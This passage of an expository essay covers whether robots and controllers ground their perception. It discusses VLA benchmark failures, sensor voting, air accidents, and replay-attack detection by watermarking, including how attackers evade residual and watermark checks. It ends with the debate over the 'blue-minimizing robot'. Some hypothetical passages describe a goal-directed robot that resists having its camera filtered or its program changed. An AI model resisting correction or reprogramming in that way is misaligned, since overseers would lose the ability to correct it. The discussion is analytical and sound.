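| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 51.4% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 75.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 25.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% |

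(Fei and colleagues measured a lower starting score for OpenVLA than the leaderboard figures would suggest.)

Moving the camera lowered scores by an average of 62 points across all ten models, and changing the arm's starting pose lowered them by 60, compared with 23 for a new background and 25 for a reworded instruction.

The camera result is evidence that these robots use their images. UniVLA fell from 95% to 4% when its camera was moved, so it must have been using the image for something. By contrast, the robot that always reached for the left end of the shelf would have done so wherever its camera stood.

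The test was also hard. The camera moved up to twice as far from the scene, or swung around it within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. The new image still contained the bottle's position, but the relation between places in the image and places on the table had changed, and the network had no information about how. Goodwin's robot with the backwards compass had a similar problem. Even a robot that located objects well from its usual camera position could fail this test.

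A wrist camera made OpenVLA-OFT much less sensitive to changes in the outside camera's position. When the outside camera was moved, the model kept about 60% of its successes, compared with 17% for the version without a wrist camera. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its view of an object doesn't depend on where the outside camera stands.

Starting the arm in a different pose is a better test of whether the robot is replaying a stored path. The networks output movements relative to the gripper's current position, so a robot that repeats a stored series of movements from a start 10 centimetres too far left will finish 10 centimetres too far left. A robot that compared its gripper's position with the bottle's would correct the error on the way. Large losses in performance would be expected from replay, but they don't prove it, because an arm in an unusual pose also produces an unusual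 camera image, which could itself cause failures.

When Fei and colleagues then blacked out every camera image, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models still succeeded 44%, 43% and 67% of the time. This confirms that the images matter, but a network that used them only to choose among stored paths would also fail without them.

The layout changes were of two kinds. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target made a much larger difference. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where targets are placed rather than what they are.

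Their experiments with instructions support the same conclusion. On the group of tasks that involve picking up different objects, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with a real one. When asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for the alphabet soup, the robot almost never succeeded and tended to carry out the original task.

More varied training reduced some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs with the same kinds of changes and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 22% to 30%.

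### Giving the robot false positions

Singh and Kanjilal, of ragento.ai, tried to make a stored path useless from the start. They cut LIBERO's human demonstrations into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and recorded the gripper's movement in each phase relative to the object involved. They could put the object anywhere, turn it to any angle, and recompute the movement so the gripper met it the same way. They checked every new run in a simulator and kept only the successful ones, using 132,610 for training. Most runs had a completely new layout, so a robot that went to the usual place would usually fail.

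They also split the robot's controller in two. One part finds the objects in the camera image and lists each one's type, position and angle. On new layouts, it found 99.5% of objects, with a median error of less than 3 millimetres. The other part receives this list, a compressed version of the wrist camera's view, and a brief summary of the image and instruction. It outputs 20 movements, and the robot carries out 10 of them before looking again.

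This split allowed a direct test in which Singh and Kanjilal left the camera images unchanged but gave each object on the list another object's position. They ran 200 episodes under each condition, both in LIBERO's original layouts and in layouts with objects swapped.

| What the second part received | Original layouts | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| No information from the wrist camera | 94% | 78% |
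| No object list | 96.5% | 69% |
| An object list with the positions shuffled | 21.5% | 3% |

In the original layouts, where a stored path would have worked best, false positions made most attempts fail, but removing the list of positions did no harm. The controller therefore failed because it acted on false information, and it did better with none, just as the timer did better than the inverted thermometer.

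This is much better evidence of grounded perception than a high score would be. The list tracks the objects, and the robot's movements depend on the list. The evidence for that dependence is weaker than it could be, because the experiment measured only success. Recording where the gripper went would have shown whether it reached for the false positions or failed only because the list contradicted the images.

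Singh and Kanjilal's system, RageVLA, succeeded in 59% of episodes with swapped objects across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 21% for π0.5, the best earlier model on the leaderboard. When objects changed in appearance, RageVLA succeeded in 72% of episodes and π0.5 in 96%. Singh and Kanjilal had not varied colours or textures in training. On changed tasks, RageVLA did better than π0.5, by 52% to 26% if the re-evaluation of π0.5 is right, and by a much wider margin if the leaderboard is right.

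They also moved the target by measured distances along the table and ran π0.5 through the same tests, again with 200 episodes at each distance.

| Distance the target moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

At 35 centimetres, the target was out of the arm's reach in half of the tasks, and RageVLA succeeded in 83% of the remaining episodes. It did worse along the table's other axis, succeeding in about half of the episodes at 28 centimetres.

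π0.5 must have been adjusting its reach to the object's position, within a limited range around the places it knew. A gripper that repeated its old path would close 7 centimetres from the middle of the object and should usually miss, yet π0.5 succeeded 91% of the time. At 14 centimetres it still succeeded more than half the time. Zhou and colleagues, who found similar limits for π0.5 in less clearly defined units, write that such a policy "does not perform online spatial reasoning or object localization". That is too strong for π0.5, although it may be a fair description of a model once the object is far enough from its usual place.

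How far the objects moved probably also explains part of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. π0 scored 0% on LIBERO-PRO when objects swapped places, but 70% on LIBERO-Plus when the layout changed. Some of the LIBERO-Plus changes moved the target a shorter distance, and others only added clutter.

RageVLA was trained and tested in easier conditions than a household robot would face. All the tests took place in simulation, it recognises only LIBERO's objects, and it learned to locate them from exact positions supplied by the simulator. Its training layouts covered the whole table, so swapped layouts were within the range it had trained on. Singh and Kanjilal also changed the data and the design together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Tripling the size of the part that chooses movements raised the overall score by only one point, so that part's capacity doesn't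 seem to be what limits performance.

Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, in which a large language model writes and debugs a program for each task instead of relying on imitation. The programs use ready-made tools for perception and planning movements. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE came close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed tasks. Its layouts and sensors differed from those in the earlier tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they make task difficulty an unlikely explanation for the earlier failures.

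### The same lift for a full carton

A robot may locate an object correctly but ignore its other properties, such as its weight. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested whether six models would lift an object differently when words or pictures indicated that it was heavier.

LIBERO gives every object a tenth of the density of water, so a carton of milk weighs 31.7 grams. Xu raised the weight to 308.9 grams and changed the instruction to mention a "full carton of milk". A sealed carton looks the same at either weight, so the wording was the only clue to its weight. For open mugs and bowls, Xu kept the instruction the same and made coffee or soup visible inside. The test covered 23 tasks, with 20 episodes for each version.

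People lift heavier things more slowly, so Xu compared the first ten movements each model commanded after closing the gripper on the original object and on the heavier one. Xu divided the average difference between the two sets of runs by the average difference among runs with the same object. A result of 1 means the heavier object changed the movements no more than repeating the task did.

For vertical movement, most results lay between 0.97 and 1.07. SmolVLA was an exception because it reacted to unfamiliar words in the instruction. It lifted more slowly and scored 1.38 when the instruction mentioned a full container, but it also scored 1.35 when the instruction said the container was empty and 1.40 when the wording changed without mentioning the contents. Two other models, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA, lifted faster when they could see the contents.

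Some of the robots did worse because of this. When the contents were visible, π0-FAST fell from 93% to 74% and π0.5 from 90% to 77%. SmolVLA fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction included the word "full", though rewording the instruction alone caused nearly as large a drop.

Xu also looked for information about weight inside seven models. A simple classifier, using the part of each network that processes an object's name, could tell which of two objects was heavier about 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks therefore held some information about weight, but the lifting commands hardly used it. Similarly, on Lion Air flight 610, the right-hand vane's reading was available, but MCAS did not use it.

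The models may have ignored weight because, as Dalla Riva's proof would suggest, they lost nothing by doing so. In LIBERO's training data, weight follows size, and no object is heavy enough to need a special lift. The study also tests whether the models anticipate an object's weight more than whether they respond to feeling it. Three of the models plan 50 movements at a time, and for these Xu counted only movements from the batch during which the gripper closed, so the network could not react to the load on the arm.

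### Car parts in a real factory

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much better result from real production lines. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 sorted car parts at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers, with a success rate of 96%. One model tracked the overall task, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

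Loose brackets are a better test of sight than LIBERO's fixed layouts. If they lie in a different jumble each time, a robot repeating a stored path will often close its gripper on nothing or on the wrong part of a bracket. But the bins and containers on a production line normally stay put, and a full bin offers many brackets to grasp. A robot could therefore reach the bin from memory and need its camera only for the last few centimetres, a range in which π0.5 also did well. Testing the robot after switching two bins, or moving one by 30 centimetres, would show whether it also uses its camera to find the bin.

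凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long they took. More trials would make the success rate more precise. A result of 24 successes in 25 attempts would be compatible with a true rate from about 80% to nearly 100%, while 2,400 in 2,500 would put the true rate within about one percentage point of 96%.

In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) quotes Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robot's maker, Apptronik, as saying that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the robot, but it is weaker as evidence of perception, because even OpenVLA often succeeded in changed surroundings on LIBERO-PRO, where it could not cope with swapped objects.

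Scores on broader tests have been lower. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the company's figures for the previous model. It scored 74.2% on general picking and placing with a pair of gripper arms, and on a humanoid it scored 68.4% when picking things up from a table and 45.7% from the floor. For the new model, Google DeepMind reported improvements of 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline on more than 200 real tasks, but its success rate can't be worked out from those figures.

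An older chart in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the closest evidence of what happens when the scene changes. Its scores include credit for partly finished tasks. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 with visual changes, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 on what the company calls action generalization. In the company's technical reports, visual changes, such as new lighting or backgrounds, leave the necessary movements the same. Action generalization covers changes that require different movements, such as an object in a new place or with a new shape. The real robots had the most trouble with the same sort of change as the simulated ones, though 0.54 is far above the zeros on LIBERO-PRO.

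## How can a system notice that its sensors no longer track the world?

RageVLA failed most of its tasks when Singh and Kanjilal gave it false object positions, although its camera images were still correct. Comparing the positions with the images could have exposed the problem. The simplest method for making comparisons like this needs only spare sensors. Other methods need a model of the system, a way to act on whatever the sensor measures, or training with sensors that fail.

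### Three sensors and a vote

A controller with two thermometers in a room can detect a disagreement but can't tell which thermometer is wrong. With three, it can use the median, the middle of the three readings. If only one thermometer is faulty, the median always falls within the range of the two good readings, no matter how far off the faulty one is.

Suppose each thermometer has a 1% chance of being faulty on a given day, independently of the others. The vote can go wrong only if at least two are faulty, which has a probability of

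3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Now suppose each thermometer has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1% chance that something disables all three at once. Each one is as reliable as before, but the probability that the vote goes wrong is now

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

| Thermometers | Vote can go wrong, independent faults | Vote can go wrong, some faults shared |
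|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 100 |
| 3 | 1 day in 3,400 | 1 day in 800 |
| 5 | 1 day in 100,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |

Extra thermometers can't reduce the error from a fault they all share. Ariane 501's spare unit was no help because it ran the same software as the active one. *Perception of the Environment* (Drasar, 2022) gives an example from computer security. A security program can query the operating system in many different ways to find out what is running, but if an intruder has taken over the functions that handle these queries, every result will leave the intruder out.

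### Qantas 72: a filter with a gap

A vote can also fail because of how the software handles a reading it has rejected. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send occasional false values, or spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit probably labelled one quantity's value as another. It sent the false angles of attack as valid data.

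The flight control computers compared the angles from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with almost every kind of spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through.

Two minutes after the trouble started, the computers responded to such spikes by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

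The other two units worked normally throughout the flight, so a plain median of the three angles would have ignored every spike. The ATSB found that the manufacturer's reviews, safety assessment and simulations had all missed the flaw because they had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. The incident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, rare enough to meet the certification requirements for a failure of that severity. Airbus redesigned the software afterwards.

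### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A controller with only one sensor can still check it against a model. The difference between a reading and the model's prediction is the residual, and dividing it by σ, its usual standard deviation, gives the normalized residual:

z = (reading − prediction) / σ

In the heated room from earlier, the next reading should be 19 if it is 10 degrees outside, the thermometer shows 20 and the heater is off. If draughts and other disturbances give the residual a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, a next reading of 20.5 gives a z of 3. With normally distributed errors, a working thermometer produces a z of 3 or more, in either direction, about once in 370 readings.

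At one reading a minute, an alarm set at 3 would therefore go off falsely about four times a day. Setting it at 4 would reduce this to once in 11 days, but the alarm would then usually miss a sudden error of 1.5 degrees.

If the thermometer sticks at 15, the heater is on and the model predicts 17.5, so z is −5 and the alarm goes off at once. If it sticks at 20, the model predicts 19 every time, so z is 2 and each reading passes, but ten such readings in a row would be very suspicious. Engineers can catch this by adding up the squares of recent z values. The total for these ten readings is 40, while a working thermometer averages 10. If the residuals are independent, a working thermometer would produce a total that high only about once in 59,000 sets of ten readings. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) compares tests of this kind with tests of single readings,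 and calculates how much harm an attacker could do without setting off either.

Slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose the thermometer's error grows by a hundredth of a degree per step. After 300 steps it reads three degrees too high, so the controller keeps the room three degrees too cold. But the model predicts each reading from the previous one, which has almost the same error. The average residual is therefore only about 0.3 degrees, and 99% of readings pass a test with a threshold of 3. Averaging over a longer period would reveal the 0.3 degrees, but an accurate thermometer would produce the same residual if the outside air were three degrees warmer than the model assumed.

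A replayed recording can pass even more easily. The thermometer that repeated 19, 21 and 20 never differs from the model's predictions by more than 0.1 degrees, because the controller responds to each recorded reading with the command that would have led to the next one. When it was 0 degrees outside, the room fell to about 10 degrees, but the readings would still have passed if the model had assumed it was 10 degrees outside. With an outdoor thermometer, the model would have predicted 20.1, 18.9 and 18 instead of 21, 20 and 19. Each reading would have been about a degree higher than predicted, and testing several readings together would have detected the difference.

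In *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014) explain that an attacker can replay sensor readings from normal operation while sending harmful commands to the machinery. They credit Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, with drawing researchers' attention to the problem.

### Testing a sensor by acting

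In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against attacks that replay old sensor readings. An abstract of their work in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares such an attack to playing old security footage during a burglary. Their controller adds a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands and checks whether the sensor readings reflect it.

Suppose a room has an accurate thermometer and a heater with adjustable power, and the controller corrects every deviation it measures. Before each command, the controller tosses a coin. On heads it adds enough heat to make the room half a degree warmer, and on tails it reduces the heat by the same amount. It then subtracts a prediction that ignores the toss from the next reading, reverses the sign of the difference if the coin landed tails, and averages the results across tosses.

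With a working thermometer, the average is about 0.5 degrees. A replayed recording contains the effects of old coin tosses, which are unrelated to the new ones, so the average is about zero. After 25 readings, the standard error of this average is 0.1 degrees for the working thermometer and 0.14 for the recording, so the controller can easily tell them apart.

A frozen thermometer would also average about zero. One that always reads three degrees too high would pass, because its readings still rise and fall with the room's temperature, while an inverted one would respond to the coin in the wrong direction. The watermark therefore tests whether readings depend on the room's present temperature, which is what grounded perception requires, but it is a weak test of their accuracy. Moving the red cup tested a robot in a similar way, though here the system runs the experiment on itself. An old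 recording can pass a residual test, which checks only that the readings fit the commands and the model, but it can't contain the results of coin tosses made after it was recorded.

The watermark makes control less steady. In this example, disturbances alone give the room's temperature a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the coin raises it to 0.71. Halving the watermark would reduce that to 0.56, but the controller would need 100 readings instead of 25 to reach the same confidence.

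Researchers have looked for ways to reduce how much watermarking degrades control. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, calculate the best trade-off between control and detection, including for systems whose parameters are unknown at first. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the watermark and the controller together. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes a scheme that applies the watermark only periodically. Ahmed (2022), in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS*, reports experiments on WADI, a water-distribution testbed.

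*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (2026) shows that the original scheme fails against an attacker who can work out the system's model. An attacker who sees the commands and knows how the room responds can calculate what a working thermometer would show. A broken thermometer can't do this, so the weakness matters more for sabotage than for ordinary faults.

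A system can test a sensor by acting on the world only if it can change what the sensor measures. A thermostat can warm a room to test its thermometer, but a robot that carries an umbrella can't make it rain to test its rain sensor.

### A robot that learned when to rely on its map

Walking robots constantly test their sensors, because every footstep shows whether the ground is where their map puts it. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Takahiro Miki and colleagues used this feedback to train a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The robot maps ground heights with laser scanners or depth cameras, and also senses its joints and its body's motion. The map is often wrong because tall grass looks solid, a shiny metal floor can look like a trench, and slipping feet make the robot misjudge its position, which distorts the map.

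Like the earlier camera-free controller, this one was a student network trained to copy a teacher that had exact terrain data, but this student received a corrupted map as well as body sensing. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of cases and large offsets, as if it had shifted, in 30%. In the other 10%, noise made the map useless. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain, which rewarded it for combining the map with what its legs had recently encountered.

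Inside the student network, a gate multiplies each of 96 terrain features by a number between 0 and 1 before passing it on. The network calculates these numbers from the map, the body sensors and its memory, without being given a rule for recognising a bad map. Averaged over ten kinds of terrain, the gate reduced the student's error in copying the teacher by 11.5% when the map was good, but by only 4.5% when it was very noisy. The gate therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting the robot make fuller use of a good map. A version without the gate had already learned much of the caution about bad maps.

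Miki and colleagues tested the real robot with several kinds of misleading input:

| Test | What the sensors provided | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Soft foam block | A solid step | Stepped on it, then lowered its estimate of the ground |
| Clear acrylic block | Roughly flat ground | Hit it, then raised its estimate and its feet |
| Covered sensors on stairs | Random noise | Hit the first step, then climbed; landed hard on the way down but kept its balance |
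| Slippery platform | A map that shifted as the feet slid | Stepped faster and relied on body sensing until the map settled |

With an accurate map, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the camera-free controller began to struggle at 20 centimetres. The robot also walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as with the camera-free controller.

The robot took 78 minutes to complete a 2.2-kilometre mountain trail in Switzerland, two minutes longer than a hiking guide suggests for people, and never fell. It stopped only to have its batteries replaced and a loose shoe fixed. In DARPA's underground competition, four robots using the controller covered more than 1,700 metres without falling, in conditions that included dust, fog and smoke.

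Those results don't extend to cliffs. When something blocks the view and leaves a gap in the map, the controller assumes the ground continues. Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might therefore step off an edge and fall. They suggest that a future version could estimate its uncertainty explicitly and probe doubtful ground with a foot.

The controller in *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates terrain features from a depth camera, along with how wrong those estimates are likely to be. Based on the likely error, a gate can block the camera's information completely. To avoid switching rapidly between open and closed, the gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when the score reaches 0.8.

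In simulations with badly corrupted images, the robot crossed five kinds of ordinary terrain in 95% to 100% of attempts. A version without the gate or the uncertainty estimate still succeeded in 73% to 96%. A third version, whose teacher had never practised walking without terrain information, failed every time. Most of the robustness therefore came from learning to walk without terrain information, and detecting bad images added less.

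On a real robot, Wang and colleagues covered the camera, dazzled it with a flashlight and waved a mirror in front of it, among other tests. The robot failed only on stairs with strong motion blur, succeeding in three of five attempts at half a metre per second and two of five at one metre per second. The team didn't test jumps across gaps with corrupted images, because a robot can't feel the far side of a gap before it jumps.

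Other recent systems differ mainly in how they combine the two kinds of sensing. *CAP* (2026), on humanoid robots, criticises all-or-nothing switches for discarding images that are only partly corrupted, and blends vision and body sensing continuously. *KiVi* (2025) processes them separately, and its robot kept walking steadily with the camera fully covered. In *Online Learning of Robust Legged Odometry with Minimal Exteroceptive Supervision* (2026), the robot uses outside sensing, when available, to learn as it works how its body readings relate to its movement. It can then fall back on those readings alone to estimate its movement.

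### After the alarm

Detecting a failed sensor helps a system cope with the failure only if the system has another source of information. An alarm can show that the room's thermometer has failed, but not how warm the room is. With an outdoor thermometer, the controller could run the heater for a fraction of the steps equal to (20 − outside temperature)/30, which would keep the room at 20 degrees on average as the weather changed. Without one, it could only follow a fixed schedule. Even a perfect alarm would be useless to a system balancing a broom if nothing else measured the broom's lean.

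Air France flight 447 still had other sources of information after its airspeed readings failed. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, according to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft had three probes, and its flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. They rejected any speed that differed too much from the other two, and rejected those two as well if they disagreed. Another check responded if the chosen speed fell by more than 30 knots in a second.

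The ice affected all three probes. A shared fault like this can defeat a vote among sensors, but one speed reading was wrong for 29 seconds, another for 54 and the third for at most 61. The computers detected the inconsistency, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections against a stall.

That left two copilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. All three airspeed readings agreed again about a minute after the fault began, but by then the stall warning was sounding. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

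Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots rely on the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust, neither of which depends on the probes. Neither copilot called for it. They had not practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The cockpit displays didn't help them identify the fault. Several systems had traced the problem to its source, but their messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and none clearly showed that the airspeeds disagreed.

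A check meant to exclude bad data also silenced a correct warning. The aircraft's computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

BEA also blamed poor coordination between the copilots, the effect of surprise, and the industry's failure to learn from earlier cases of iced probes. It recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning for when the computers detect a fault of this kind. It also recommended that the regulator require a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

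## Does a system still pursue a goal once its sensing has failed?

A system that cannot detect its sensor's failure usually carries on as before. Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, imagines a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward, scans with the camera, and fires the laser wherever the camera registers enough blue. Anyone watching it in an ordinary room would conclude that it exists to destroy blue objects. It might be a surgical robot that burns away cancer cells marked with blue dye.

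Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Each time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, without effect. Somebody then puts a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so yellow things look blue, and the robot starts shooting them. It doesn't try to stop anyone fitting the lens, and it doesn't switch to shooting things that look yellow, because its program contains no instructions about lenses.

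Adding intelligence doesn't help if the firing mechanism doesn't use it. Alexander imagines a human-level mind in a side module that understands projectors and notices that the targets are now yellow, but the laser keeps firing at whatever registers as blue.

The robot has failed at its builders' objective, which was about blue objects in the world. People who discuss the example disagree about whether the robot itself ever had a goal.

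### Whose goal was it?

Alexander thinks the robot had no goal, and calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its builders wanted to destroy blue things, but they programmed it only with a rule for firing a laser. He doesn't think it helps to say the robot had a more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever looks blue except for holograms, because an observer could revise that description after every failure. He compares this to overfitting a curve.

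Richard Kennaway replied that the robot is a control system. In a room where the laser destroys blue objects, the robot controls the number of those objects by firing the laser whenever the number is above its target of zero. Blue objects that the laser can't destroy are a disturbance too great for the system to counteract. Kennaway compared asking whether it is still a control system in that case to asking whether a table with a broken leg is still a table.

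Alexander objected that nothing in the robot's program represents the number of blue objects. Kennaway thinks nothing needs to, because the feedback loop includes the room as well as the program. A thermostat on a workbench seems only to respond to a stimulus, since warming its sensor opens a switch, but in a house it keeps the temperature steady. Putting a candle next to it will make the rest of the house colder, which baffles anyone who doesn't know the thermostat is there.

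The candle also shows that the thermostat is really controlling the temperature at its own sensor. According to perceptual control theory, a psychological theory that Kennaway works on, living things act to keep their own perceptions at certain levels. If the theory applied to the robot, the robot's goal would be for its camera to register no blue. By that standard, the robot succeeds with the inverting lens on, because shooting yellow things reduces the blue that the camera registers, but it still fails with the hologram.

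Alexander answered that a robot with this perceptual goal should shoot its own camera once and then stay still. Another commenter pointed out that a system can have a goal without pursuing it efficiently. That is true, but if the goal allows for any amount of inefficiency, we can't use it to predict anything that we couldn't already predict from the program.

In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Stuart Armstrong says that if engineers had trained the robot by rewarding it for blasting blue objects, it would seem to be a blue-minimising machine after all, though a badly designed one. In the better design he sketches, the robot is destroying dyed cancer cells when it notices that some cancer cells aren't blue, that some healthy cells are, and that it gets less reward if it blasts too hard. It infers that blue was probably a rough stand-in for cancer, acts cautiously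 while several goals are still plausible, and asks its programmers which one they meant. Armstrong says that engineers would have to design this behaviour in, because it would not arise naturally from training with rewards.

A robot that treats blue only as a sign of its target might cope with a lens that changes the colours it sees, because it would have a reason to look for other signs.

### Which disagreements would change what the robot does?

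Alexander and Kennaway expect the robot to make the same movements, so they disagree about the word "goal". Other differences would show up in behaviour. Suppose two robots, both more capable than this one, can plan ahead and understand lenses and projectors. One chooses actions that reduce the blue its camera registers, and the other chooses actions that reduce the number of blue things in the world.

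| What happens | Alexander's robot | Planner that reduces the blue it registers | Planner that reduces blue things in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A projector casts a blue hologram | Fires at the hologram | Covers its camera or destroys the projector | Destroys the projector |
| Somebody tries to fit a filter that blocks blue light | Allows it, and never fires again | Allows it | Resists |
| The inverting lens is already on | Fires at yellow things | Fires at yellow things or covers its camera | Removes the lens or fires at things that look yellow |

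In his reply to Kennaway, Alexander proposed a test much like the one with the filter. A robot whose goal was to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it, because the new program would leave more terrorists alive. Alexander's robot lets anyone fit a lens, so by this test it has no goal. Thermostats and bacteria would fail too. People who want to use the word "goal" for them will reject the test, but they would still agree with those who accept it about which machines resist interference.

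A robot's behaviour doesn't always reveal whether it has a model and a goal. In the discussion of Alexander's post, Wei Dai described a robot that does have both. It represents the world as a grid of coloured squares, predicts that any blue square it shoots will change colour, and prefers grids with less blue. It would behave exactly like Alexander's robot, even when faced with a hologram, because its model is too crude to include projectors. Commenters disagreed about whether this robot wants less blue in its grid or in the world. Those goals would lead to different behaviour only in a robot that could change its own camera or model.

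### Definitions that require sensing

Some definitions of an agent require it to sense, so a system that can no longer sense is not an agent under them. Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time. The system must pursue its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later. They accept a thermostat as an agent but not a payroll program, because the program's output would not normally affect its later input.

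By this definition, a system can stop being an agent when its surroundings change. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which stops being an agent in the dark. A thermostat would stop being an agent for the same reason if its thermometer were stuck or played back recorded readings, because heating the room would no longer change the readings. But a thermostat with an inverted thermometer is still an agent while it overheats the house, and so is Alexander's robot while it shoots yellow things. The definition depends on whether the system is connected to its surroundings, not on how well it performs.

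Someone else might call the robot in the dark an agent that can't see. This disagreement is about the word "agent", since both sides expect the robot to do the same things and to recover when the lights come on. Franklin and Graesser quote Russell and Norvig's textbook, which describes the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

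In *Feedback is central to agency*, Flint emphasises that an agent brings the whole system towards a target configuration in many different environments, because its behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour. A car on an empty, precisely known route could follow a fixed list of turns, but it needs sensors if there are other vehicles whose positions nobody knows in advance. Flint doesn't require an agent to have beliefs, which he sees as a by-product of designs that separate perception from planning. A tree has no such separation, but it grows less where it is shaded, and its roots shift when its water source moves.

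Goldberg's gripper shows that a system can meet some of this definition's conditions but not others. It brings a part to the same orientation from any starting angle, but its actions never depend on what happened before. It also needs a new plan for each shape of part. The thermostat that played back a recording had an even narrower range, since it worked only in mild weather.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude success by chance and goals that would be achieved without any action. They also distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it, and note that a thermostat sets no goals of its own. When its thermometer fails, the householder rather than the thermostat therefore loses control of the temperature. The householder still has the same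 goal, and one who lights a stove instead may still be in control of the broader goal of keeping warm.

According to Chin and colleagues, a system can achieve goals reliably only if it has a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Goldberg's gripper is a counterexample, because it straightened parts in almost all trials without sensing them. One could reply that people measured the part beforehand and that the factory checks it afterwards. This would save the claim by attributing the sensing to the organisation that uses the machine rather than to the machine itself. The claim is much more plausible for systems in changing surroundings, and Chin and colleagues cite Air France flight 447 as a case where failed sensors led to a complete loss of control.

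### Treating a machine as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated the question as one about prediction. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance assumes that a system has beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. With a chess computer, this is far easier than working through the program. It doesn't help with a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 15 degrees, because the observer can predict everything the thermostat will do just by knowing that the heater is always on.

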